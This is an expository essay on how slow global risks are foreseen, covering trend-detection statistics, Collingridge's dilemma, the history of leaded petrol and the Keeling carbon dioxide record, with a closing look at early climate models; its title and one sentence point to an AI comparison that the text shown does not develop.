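# How societies foresee slow global risks: climate monitoring, simulation and pollution control, and their counterparts for AI

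## What it takes to see a slow risk coming

A slow risk is a harm that accumulates over years or decades, so people can measure its causes before its worst effects arrive. The standard twentieth-century examples are lead from petrol, acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming. Whether a society can use an early warning depends on whether it already has well-maintained instruments, models, people whose job is to weigh the evidence, and rules that oblige someone to act on it. A lucky prediction by one scientist is usually less useful because nobody can check it or follow it up.

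A risk that builds up slowly can still end suddenly. The International Risk Governance Council's *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* describes dangers whose growth is "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts" and which may end in an abrupt shift from one state to another. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls the political form of such a threat a creeping crisis, in which the potential for damage and people's attention to it grow at different speeds. Many Americans were dying of AIDS in the early 1980s, yet the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. When authorities deal competently with an early symptom, people may even stop worrying while the underlying cause keeps growing. Boin and colleagues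 still see some reason for optimism, since a slow build-up gives authorities time to act, provided they realise that the time is running out.

### Four capacities

Using that time takes four separate capacities. Measurement means taking readings of the same quantity, to the same standard, for long enough to show a change. Simulation means working out from known causes what would happen if present practice continued or stopped. Assessment means reviewing the existing evidence for decision-makers and telling them how far to trust it. Rules turn evidence into action through limits, treaties, or thresholds at which somebody has to act.

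A man of fifty whose blood pressure is slowly rising feels nothing. He needs a cuff that gives accurate readings, a risk calculator that converts a reading into his chance of a stroke over the coming decades, a doctor who weighs both against the rest of his health, and a standing agreement that he will start taking tablets above a certain reading. If the cuff reads fifteen points low, even the most conscientious doctor with the best calculator will send him home. If the cuff is accurate but nobody has worked out what a reading implies for later life, he can't tell how much danger he is in. Without the doctor, he has no good way to decide between the calculator's result and the opinion of a relative who dismisses it. Without the agreement, he can put off the tablets every year, because their side effects would start this week and a stroke would be twenty years away.

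The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of fourteen hazards, describes the man's last difficulty on the scale of a society. The costs of preventive action are tangible, often immediate and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, usually come later and fall on nobody in particular.

Societies can use these capacities in different orders. Scientists can use a simulation to warn of a risk before any instrument shows a change, and a government can adopt a rule requiring the measurements that later justify it.

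### Lead time, false alarms and misses

Lead time is the time between a credible warning and the point at which action comes too late to prevent most of the harm. Both points are hard to date at the time, because people dispute which warning was credible and often learn only afterwards when it became too late. In hindsight, the warnings look very early. The European Environment Agency dated the first reports of injury from radiation to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and the signal for action on CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, to 1974.

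In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), David Gee counts more than forty years of research and public debate about smoking, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before governments applied what scientists knew about lung cancer. He argues that governments missed their chance to act on a likely hazard in the 1950s and 1960s, and that by the 1990s they could only prevent a harm that everybody already knew about.

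A society that acts on warnings will sometimes act on a false alarm, a risk that proves unreal or minor. Critics of the precautionary principle (the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm) have long argued that it leads to false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tried to count them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that other writers had offered as examples, and counted a case only if a government had regulated and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Four cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern leaf corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still inconclusive. The four false alarms mainly cost money, although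 the swine flu measures also led to some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count supports this less firmly than it seems to. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply to an earlier publication of the same study, Cox objected that its criteria were questionable and that it labeled many highly uncertain risks "real". The test is also lopsided, because science can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its class "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Some of the open cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody can yet prove to be false. Comparing the four proven false alarms with the many misses in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the successor to the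 2001 study, doesn't help either, because its editors chose their case studies on expert advice and not at random. These objections still leave a more modest finding, that proven false alarms are hard to find even for people who look for them. The editors of the 2001 study had invited industry representatives to submit some, and no suitable example emerged.

### How long one must watch

Much of the lead time can go on finding out whether anything is changing at all. Monthly readings of temperature or ozone jump about, and a real trend has to emerge from the scatter. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long this takes. They assume a steady trend of ω a year, with monthly readings that scatter around it with standard deviation σ (the noise). Neighbouring months resemble each other with a correlation φ, which is 0 if each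 month is independent of the last and approaches 1 if each closely follows it. After n years the standard error of the estimated trend is roughly

(σ / n^(3/2)) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

The uncertainty in an estimated trend falls with the length of the record to the power of 3/2, because a longer record contains more readings and spreads them over more time. Correlation between readings makes a trend harder to detect. Where one warm month tends to follow another, chance alone produces long stretches that look like trends.

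The analyst also needs a rule for declaring that a trend exists. Weatherhead and colleagues take the usual one, that the estimate must exceed twice its standard error, which keeps the chance of declaring a trend where there is none at about 5%. They also require a 90% chance of catching a trend that is real. For that the true trend must equal about 3.3 standard errors: 2 to satisfy the rule, and roughly 1.3 more as a margin against bad luck. Setting ω equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of years needed:

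n = [(3.3 × σ/ω) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

For a temperature record with noise of 0.15 °C and a trend of 0.02 °C a year, 3.3 × 0.15 / 0.02 is 24.75. If the months are independent, detecting the trend takes 24.75^(2/3), or about 8.5 years. If the correlation between successive months, φ, is 0.8, the square root of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) is 3. Multiplying 24.75 by 3 gives 74.25, which raises the detection time to about 18 years. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would expect to detect the same warming in less than half the time it takes.

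The figure 3.3 depends on a policy choice about how much risk of a false alarm to accept. Accepting a one-in-five chance instead of one in twenty would lower the figure to about 2.6 and shorten the wait from 18 years to about 15. Gee's list of barriers to timely action includes a related tension between the strong evidence scientists want before they accept a cause and the weaker evidence that may be enough for a sensible policy.

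How long it takes to detect a trend depends as much on the noise in the data as on the size of the trend, so it matters what is measured and where. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a change of 5% a decade in ground-level ozone would take 12 years of readings at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 in Samoa. Where there is almost no noise, a handful of observations can be enough. Gee notes that between four and seven cases of very rare cancers led to prompt regulation of diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women, and of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC. Planners cannot know the waiting time precisely in advance, because it takes years to estimate φ, the autocorrelation of the noise. For ozone readings at Tateno in Japan the formula gives 13.6 years, but with only two years of data from which to estimate φ, the range would be 9 to 20.

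A gap in a record need not do great harm. If the same instrument resumes after a year, still correctly calibrated, the record loses twelve readings but keeps its full span. The damage is serious when something else changes at the break, such as the sensor, the site or the procedure. Later readings are then higher or lower by an unknown amount, and the analyst has to estimate that jump from the same data as the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that an unknown jump halfway through a record doubles the standard error of the trend, just as doubling the noise would, and lengthens the wait to detect it by up to 59%. In the temperature example, a wait of 8.5 years becomes about 13.5, and one of 18 years becomes up to 28.

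Overlooking the jump is worse than having to estimate it. If the monthly values are independent, a jump of 0.1 °C halfway through a ten-year record creates a false trend of 0.015 °C a year, three quarters of the real trend in the example. Something like this seems to have happened at Huancayo in Peru, where the ozone record showed an apparent loss of 1.07 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) a year. Once Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a sudden drop in November 1982, the yearly loss shrank to 0.04 units, indistinguishable from zero. Apparent trends in temperature at Hao in the Pacific and in ultraviolet radiation at Albuquerque disappeared in the same way.

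The remedy is to run the old and new instruments side by side long enough to measure the jump. In a ten-year record with φ at 0.5 and a break in the middle, the standard error is 1.8 times that of an unbroken record, and a good comparison cuts it to 1.2 times. Someone has to pay to run both instruments before anyone knows whether the record will matter.

Starting a record late causes a similar problem. To judge a change, people need a baseline, the level of the quantity before human influence. Scientists can't take those readings later and can at best reconstruct them from traces such as air trapped in ice. A late start also shortens lead time. In the example with φ at 0.8, a record begun on the day of the first warning needs 18 years for detection alone, whereas a good record that is already 18 years old may need no additional years.

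The formula assumes a constant rate of change, but some harms accelerate. It also shows only that a quantity is changing. Explaining why it is changing and predicting what comes next requires a model.

### Collingridge's dilemma

While the analyst waits, the cause of the trend may be spreading. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, built *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) around this difficulty. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that a technology can be controlled early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he writes, control "has become costly and slow".

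Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

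Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than rely on better prediction, which he did not think would resolve the dilemma. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. In practice, this means keeping several technical options open, or building many small units instead of a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his other ideas. In a 2013 concept note for the IRGC, Len Fisher comes close to Collingridge's position. He argues that resilient structures, able to adapt quickly to sudden change, are the best and often the only way to cope with slow-developing catastrophes.

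Croy argues that flexibility needs foresight too, so it can't fully replace prediction as Collingridge advises. If it could, long records and simulations would be poor investments. Flexibility costs money, and a designer has to decide how much of it to buy and which mistakes to guard against. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes any better than the harm the fumes would do. Croy's objection seems right against the pure form of Collingridge's advice, but it doesn't make early prediction any easier. Croy thinks people can predict some consequences of most technologies with some reliability, and that how much they can predict is an empirical question.

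The record since 1980 fits this middle view fairly well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates knowing enough about a risk from having the legal, political and technical means to control it, two conditions that Collingridge had tied to a single sequence in time. A new machine may cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants from combustion, and regulators have often dealt with such harms successfully, though late. In civil aviation the risks are harder to calculate, but a limited number of competent organisations can build in layers of protection. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was diffuse and hard to define.

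According to the article, controls that lag behind a growing burden and then catch up count as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change occurs in the meantime. Where that is in doubt, it is especially hard to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence until it may be too late. Policy writers now call this choice the evidence dilemma.

For artificial intelligence (AI), the questions are which of the four capacities exist in 2026, how well they work, and whether AI needs them in the form they took for climate and pollution.

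## Lead in petrol, 1921 to 2021: early warnings without independent measurement

Engineers in the early 1920s wanted engines that compressed the fuel more before igniting it, because they get more work out of the same petrol. But at higher compression, ordinary petrol burns too early and the engine knocks. On 9 December 1921, a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tested petrol blended with tetraethyl lead, and the engine ran more quietly and with more power, according to a centenary article in The Conversation. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature.

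Doctors had long known that lead damages the nerves, but nobody had measured how the small amounts in exhaust would affect the public. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked the company about this. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind the additive, replied that there were no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Needleman and Gee describe the exchange in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. Herbert Needleman later became a central figure in the dispute over lead, so the chapter is partly a participant's account.

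### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924 a worker named Ernest Oelgert began to hallucinate at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey, and he died within days. Four of his colleagues also died, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more men died at a DuPont plant and at the Dayton laboratory. New York State banned leaded petrol. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation approve the drafts. The Bureau published its reassuring results the day after the fifth Bayway death. Several leading physicians, including the Surgeon General, thought the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

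On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, doctors and trade unions together in Washington. The United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records how Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated the lead in street air from the carbon monoxide level, which he already knew. A man breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. If one part in 10,000 is carbon monoxide, he inhales nearly half a litre of it. Henderson reckoned that exhaust carried a little over a milligram of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide, so the man would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day. A milligram a day was thought almost certain to poison him. Henderson assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe and conceded that some would stick in the silencer, but his estimate was still a better basis for judgement than Midgley's guess.

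Henderson also predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee say he made this prediction at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* traces it to a speech he gave a month earlier.

Frank Howard, speaking for the industry, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Participants at the conference hardly discussed the alternatives, although Midgley had driven a car on a blend containing 30% alcohol in 1921 and praised the fuel to fellow engineers. Alcohol from farm waste would have been expensive, at about two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, were telling the press that no other known material would do the job.

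The Ethyl Corporation had already suspended sales voluntarily. Some delegates wanted the conference to call for a halt until a committee had reported. After a long argument over the wording, the delegates unanimously asked for a committee of seven experts and endorsed the company's temporary suspension as wise. They also resolved that only public money should pay for the investigation. No federal law allowed the Public Health Service to stop the sale of a harmful substance, so even after a damning report, stopping sales would have depended on the states or the company's good will.

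The committee examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers in seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations controlled distribution and use, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that research must continue. Its caution was justified, because such a short study could easily miss slow poisoning. Suppose the members had initially put the probability of harm at 50%, and their study had a 20% chance of detecting harm if it existed and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it did not. Finding no harm would then have lowered that probability to about 46%. Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service never carried out the long-term research the committee had requested.

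### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist from Cincinnati, had promised the conference that the industry would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public. Until then, he said, people should treat such a useful material "solely on the basis of facts" and not discard it because of opinions. His position that a product stays in use until somebody demonstrates harm came to be called Kehoe's rule.

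The rule sounds reasonable if somebody independent is looking for the harm. According to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next forty years. With DuPont, they gave $130,000 to start a laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, add that industry-funded researchers sometimes needed approval before they could publish. The public could therefore learn very little from the absence of evidence of harm. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, estimates that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

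Kehoe also argued on scientific grounds that lead in the body is natural. He had compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men in other jobs at the same plant, and found lead in the excreta of both groups. He concluded that its presence alone could not be a sign of poisoning. David Edsall of Harvard and others objected that the second group had been breathing the same fumes. By Kehoe's own account, his control animals had also absorbed lead, after the company stored returned cans of the concentrated fluid in their room.

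Kehoe eventually accepted the criticism of his controls and looked for people with no exposure to industry. In a remote farming village outside Mexico City, he found lead in the villagers and in their food and utensils. He took the villagers' levels as the baseline and inferred that the body could cope with that much lead. This inference was weak because it assumed that a level found everywhere must be natural.

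### Patterson's baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead to find the age of the Earth. He calculated an age of about 4.5 billion years from the proportions of lead isotopes, which are atoms of lead with different masses. His samples held so little lead that traces from reagents and the surroundings kept spoiling the measurements, and he took great care to keep this contamination out.

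The contamination made him suspicious. A measurement includes the lead in the sample plus any that got in during collection and analysis. If an ancient sample contains 1 unit of lead, a modern one contains 100, and contamination adds 50 to each, the readings are 51 and 150, so a hundredfold rise looks like a threefold one. A laboratory that doesn't know how much lead it is adding can still get the baseline wrong after decades of measurements.

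With cleaner methods, Patterson could look for lead from before the industrial age. He sampled tuna from deep in the Pacific, mummies from before the Iron Age found in sandy soil, and slices of Greenland ice cores. He could date each slice, so the ice gave him a history of lead in the atmosphere. Needleman and Gee report that he and his colleagues estimated the lead in modern bodies at about 600 times the pre-industrial level. Even Roman times would have been a poor baseline, because later ice measurements showed that the air then held about four times the natural amount of lead.

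In a 1965 article, Patterson distinguished "typical" lead levels, which people actually carried, from "natural" levels, which they would have carried before human contamination. Kehoe had treated the two as the same. By Patterson's estimate of the natural level, neither the plant workers nor the Mexican farmers were an unexposed group. If exposed workers carry 700 times the natural amount of lead and their controls carry 600 times, comparing them can show only the effect of the extra lead, not any harm common to both groups.

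The journal had asked Kehoe to review the manuscript. He recommended publication so that others could demolish it, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology. The complaint had some merit, because a geochemical baseline can show how far exposure has risen without showing that anyone is ill. Patterson thought classical lead poisoning was the extreme end of a continuum, but in 1965 he could not demonstrate this in children. By his own account, representatives of the Ethyl Corporation then offered him research money for results that would favour their cause. He refused, and soon afterwards lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

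Patterson testified at Senate hearings in 1966 that natural processes released about 10,000 tonnes of lead each year, while industry and traffic released millions. Kehoe maintained at the same hearings that there was no evidence of danger to the public. The dispute was now public, but no government agency yet had the power to act on it.

### Two rules for one additive

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate fuel, and the agency issued two rules on lead in petrol. To meet limits on carbon monoxide and smog, carmakers chose the catalytic converter, which uses platinum to clean exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum, so one rule required petrol stations to supply nearly lead-free fuel for new cars. The other cut the lead in petrol as a whole to protect health. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted this health rule in their first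 years at the agency, had to explain why it was needed when the converter rule would remove the lead anyway as new cars replaced old ones.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, and not only to protect catalytic converters, because old cars would take many years to disappear and somebody might invent a converter that tolerated lead. The health evidence was hard to assemble. A first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation relating lead in the air to lead in the blood, and critics pointed out that it ignored other sources. The EPA then turned to studies of children who swallowed contaminated dust near roads and smelters. It thought the geochemist Clair Patterson was probably right but did not emphasize his work, partly because his findings did not translate into a limit in grams per gallon and partly because a successful attack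 on him in court might overturn the whole rule.

Opposition also came from outside industry. The federal health department wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Many doctors feared that a campaign about petrol would draw money away from dealing with old lead paint, which was causing the worst poisonings in children. The EPA had commissioned an assessment from the National Research Council, but did not rely on it because several panel members and contributors had ties to the oil and lead companies.

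The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA and forced it to decide. The EPA issued the health rule in December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980. Judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976. The court held that under the Clean Air Act, regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The decision reversed Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, years before legislators began shifting the burden of proof for chemicals in general.

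### Teeth and blood

The health rule was already in force when Needleman published his best-known study in 1979. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth store lead for years whereas blood mainly shows recent exposure. He then compared the lead in the teeth with the children's intelligence and behaviour. Children with more lead had lower IQs, by about 5 points on average.

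Industry dismissed a loss of 5 IQ points as trivial. The loss is hard to notice in one child, but it matters a good deal across a population. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and as many above 130. If the mean falls to 95, the share below 70 rises to about 4.8% and the share above 130 falls to about 1%.

Through the 1980s and early 1990s, the lead industry tried to discredit the study and with it the case for regulation. Bridbord and Hanson write that the attempt failed and that further research supported the study's conclusions. That further research matters more than the verdict on one study, because children with more lead in their blood may also differ in family income or schooling. An international analysis later pooled seven groups of children and found that IQ fell by about 6 points as blood lead rose from below 1 to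 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by less as it rose from 10 to 20. In the 1960s, American health authorities had considered a child's blood lead elevated only when it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre.

Researchers could hardly have seen this earlier, because there were few children with low lead levels to compare with the rest. In the late 1970s, more than three quarters of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The phase-down created the comparison group that Kehoe had failed to find in Mexico.

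The fall in petrol lead also served as an experiment on the whole country. Kathryn Mahaffey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, had asked for lead to be added to the national health survey, which took blood from a sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980. In 1983, Annest and others reported that the lead used in petrol had fallen by about 50% and average blood lead by about 37%. If petrol had been the only source that changed, it would have supplied about 74% of blood lead at the start, since halving it removed 37%. The true share was probably lower, because lead from food and paint was falling too. Even so, the industry could no longer plausibly claim that airborne lead contributed a negligible amount.

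Joel Schwartz, who came to the EPA after Bridbord and Hanson, built on these figures. The measured link between lead sold in petrol and lead in blood let analysts estimate how many children a further cut would protect and compare the value of that protection with the refiners' costs. Schwartz's analyses, including the EPA's 1985 cost-benefit study, helped stop the deregulators of the 1980s from undoing the rule. They then became the basis for removing lead from petrol altogether, which the United States completed in 1995.

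### How much foresight can claim

The European Environment Agency concludes from cases like this one that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. In 1925 there was enough to justify withholding leaded petrol until somebody had studied it properly. It is less clear that anyone could then have proved harm to the public, as Kehoe's rule required. The warnings of the 1920s also did not lead directly to the phase-out. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'gift of God'?*, found that most public health experts of their own day thought the controversy had begun in the 1970s.

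The catalytic converter probably accounts for much of the fall in lead use in America. If drivers replaced a tenth of their cars each year with models that needed unleaded petrol, and all cars burned the same amount, that alone would cut lead use by about a third in four years. Lead use actually fell by about half between 1976 and 1980. Both rules were in force at the same time, and the national totals don't show how much each contributed.

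Europe offers better evidence for the value of acting on health grounds. Germany, following scientific advice, limited lead to 0.4 grams a litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, without converters. Road emissions of lead in Europe fell from 119,000 tonnes in 1975 to 62,000 in 1985, mostly before unleaded petrol was widely on sale. The move from low-lead to lead-free petrol again depended partly on luck. British campaigners wanted it to protect children's health, while Germany wanted converters because its forests were dying. Nigel Haigh, in his contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls it pure chance that the two concerns coincided in the early 1980s.

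Foresight therefore deserves credit for the early limits on lead, and for the American health rule that guarded against the risk that a lead-tolerant converter would keep leaded petrol in use. It deserves less credit for the final elimination of lead, which owed much to the catalytic converter, a device meant for other pollutants. Independent measurement did more than either the early warnings or the converter to keep lead from coming back, because by the mid-1980s anyone who wanted to relax the limits had to explain away the results of the blood survey.

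Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. One estimate puts the economic benefit of lower blood lead in the United States at $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year, mainly through higher IQ. Worldwide, leaded petrol caused millions of premature deaths, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the toll is still rising because the lead that settled in the soil will stay there for centuries.

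## The carbon dioxide record and the first climate simulations, from 1957

Clair Patterson had to work out the history of lead from ice and old bones because nobody had measured the air before it was polluted. An accurate record of carbon dioxide began in 1958, when the level was still rising slowly and few governments had reason to want such a record. Scientists already knew that the gas lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the infrared radiation that the ground emits, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had estimated that doubling it would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. But in the mid-1950s they still didn't know whether the carbon dioxide from coal and oil stayed in the air, and many assumed that the oceans took up nearly all of it. Existing measurements couldn't settle the question because they varied from place to place by far more than the expected yearly rise.

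### Keeling's method

Using equipment he built himself, Charles David Keeling, a young American chemist, had found that the air in remote places nearly always held about 310 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the afternoon, or 310 molecules per million molecules of dry air. A few well-chosen stations might therefore represent the whole atmosphere. He was able to test this during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a research campaign by 67 countries, when the US Weather Bureau let him use its new observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. His first measurement there, in 1958, was 313 ppm (Morgan and Keeling, 2025, *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*). Ralph Keeling, the second author, is his son and has run the programme since 2005.

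The instrument at Mauna Loa was an infrared gas analyser, which shines infrared light through a tube of air onto a detector. The more carbon dioxide the air contains, the more light it absorbs. Operators dry the air first, because water vapour absorbs infrared too. The signal also changes as the lamp ages and the room temperature varies, so operators regularly replace the outside air with reference gases from cylinders of air with a known amount of carbon dioxide.

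Suppose a cylinder with 420 ppm gives a signal of 50.0 and one with 440 ppm gives 54.0. Outside air that gives a signal of 52.2 contains 431 ppm. If the analyser drifts overnight and all three signals rise by one unit, the result is still 431 ppm. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which has run an independent series on the mountain since 1974, brackets its air samples with a pair of reference gases every hour.

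The accuracy of the record therefore depends on the cylinders. To measure the carbon dioxide concentration in a cylinder, Keeling used liquid nitrogen to freeze the carbon dioxide out of a measured quantity of its air, and measured the pressure of the pure gas in a known volume at a known temperature. His old laboratory at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego still freezes air samples in much the same way. The concentration in a cylinder can also drift, so cylinders need repeated checks. In the 1960s carbon dioxide was rising by less than 1 ppm a year, and an unnoticed drift of 0.1 ppm a year would have distorted the trend by more than a tenth.

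Mauna Loa is a good site because the observatory stands at 3,400 metres on bare lava, in the middle of the Pacific, far from cities and forests. But local air can still affect the measurements. The night wind sometimes carries carbon dioxide down to the instruments from vents near the summit, and in the afternoon warm air climbs the slope from the lowlands, where plants have removed some of the gas. Readings of this local air vary within the hour or change quickly from one hour to the next, whereas readings of air from the open Pacific are steady to within a few tenths of a part per million. The operators leave the unsteady hours out of the published averages, along with afternoon hours that show signs of upslope wind.

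The decades-long rise is very unlikely to have come from discarding data, though the practice invites suspicion, particularly on an active volcano. The main test for keeping a reading is how steady it is, regardless of whether it is high or low. Stations that are not on volcanoes, including one at the South Pole, show nearly the same increase.

Within two years Keeling had found that carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rises and falls by about 6 ppm every year, because northern plants take it up in summer and release it as they decay in winter. He had also found that the yearly average was rising. This rise appeared first in the South Pole readings, which have hardly any seasonal swing. With the seasonal cycle removed, the noise is perhaps 0.3 ppm and the rise is 0.75 ppm a year. For these values, the trend formula of Weatherhead and colleagues gives a detection time of one to three years, which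 helps explain how so short a record could be convincing. Later comparisons with fuel statistics showed that a little under half of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air.

Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a 'depressing' new record* (2026) reported that the average at Mauna Loa in April 2026 was about 431 ppm, a new record. April is close to the seasonal peak, so the year's average will be lower. The World Meteorological Organization gave a worldwide average of 426.8 ppm for 2025, according to Common Dreams' *'Another Year, Another New Record'* (2026). Air bubbles in ice cores indicate that the level before the industrial revolution was 280 ppm or less.

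### Who pays for a long record

Keeling kept the series going on a succession of short-term grants. In 1963, five years after it began, federal cuts to the Weather Bureau threatened scientific work at the observatory. He appealed to the National Science Foundation and saved the programme, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* recounts. The record still has a gap of about three months in early 1964, but this did no harm because the analyser and its calibration stayed the same. Keeling later wrote that such programmes have "no particular priority in the funding world", even though their value lies in their continuity. An official at the Foundation once demanded that he produce two discoveries a year from the data in return for funding.

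Funding agencies understandably hesitate to support another year of the same measurement, because it rarely leads to a discovery and other applicants offer something new. Morgan and Keeling add that agencies organise their programmes by region and discipline, so none is clearly responsible for measuring the whole planet. They say that probably fewer than 30 researchers do this work.

In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed eliminating NOAA's research office, which runs the Mauna Loa observatory and monitors greenhouse gases around the world. NOAA measures carbon dioxide at more than 50 stations, and since 1995 it has prepared the reference gases that other groups use to calibrate their instruments. Scripps prepared them before 1995, but it depends on a NOAA grant and on NOAA staff who collect its samples. *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and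 weather research* (Freedman, 2026) reports that the same budget would have cancelled a NASA satellite that tracks carbon dioxide from orbit. Ralph Keeling noted that the National Science Foundation could step in in 1963, but this time it faced cuts too.

Congress refused to end funding for the research office. The law that the president signed in January 2026 keeps the office, moves some of its programmes to the National Weather Service and gives it nearly 10% less than its estimated funding for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Freedman gives the sum as $634 million, against a request of zero. The law was only a qualified endorsement of climate monitoring. In *Senate Report 119-44*, the Senate Appropriations Committee said it was open to moving some programmes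 but complained that it had seen no detailed plans. It defended the climate laboratories mainly for their help with weather forecasts and the economy. NOAA also lost staff in 2025, and the effect on its work is still unclear.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration again proposed cuts, which would reduce funding for Mauna Loa and many other climate monitoring sites. In April a House subcommittee responded with a bill that gives NOAA $5.851 billion, about $320 million less than in 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*, 2026). In November the Senate's appropriators published a draft that keeps funding roughly level and rejects closing the research office, as Congress did for 2026 (Gerard, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by late November. The talks were deadlocked on 20 November, and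 temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026).

### A single column of air

Keeling's record established that carbon dioxide was accumulating, but scientists needed a model to find out how that would affect temperatures. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at a US government laboratory, published the first sound one in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967). Their model represents the whole atmosphere as a single column of air, divided into layers, with average sunshine and cloud.

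The computation starts with a guess at each layer's temperature. The program uses the water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone in a layer to calculate how much sunlight and infrared the layer absorbs and how much infrared it gives off. A layer that gains more energy than it loses becomes slightly warmer in the next time step.

A calculation based on radiation alone makes the ground far too hot and the air above it too cold, because it leaves out convection, in which warm air rises and carries heat upwards. Manabe and Wetherald represented convection without simulating the rising air. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, roughly the average in the real lower atmosphere, their program moved heat upwards until the fall was exactly 6.5 °C per kilometre.

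The model also needed a rule for water vapour, which is a strong greenhouse gas. Manabe and Wetherald fixed the relative humidity of each layer, which is the amount of vapour as a share of the most that air at that temperature can hold. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so a warmer column contained more of it. After adjusting the vapour, the program recalculated the radiation and repeated the cycle until the column sent as much energy to space as it absorbed from the sun.

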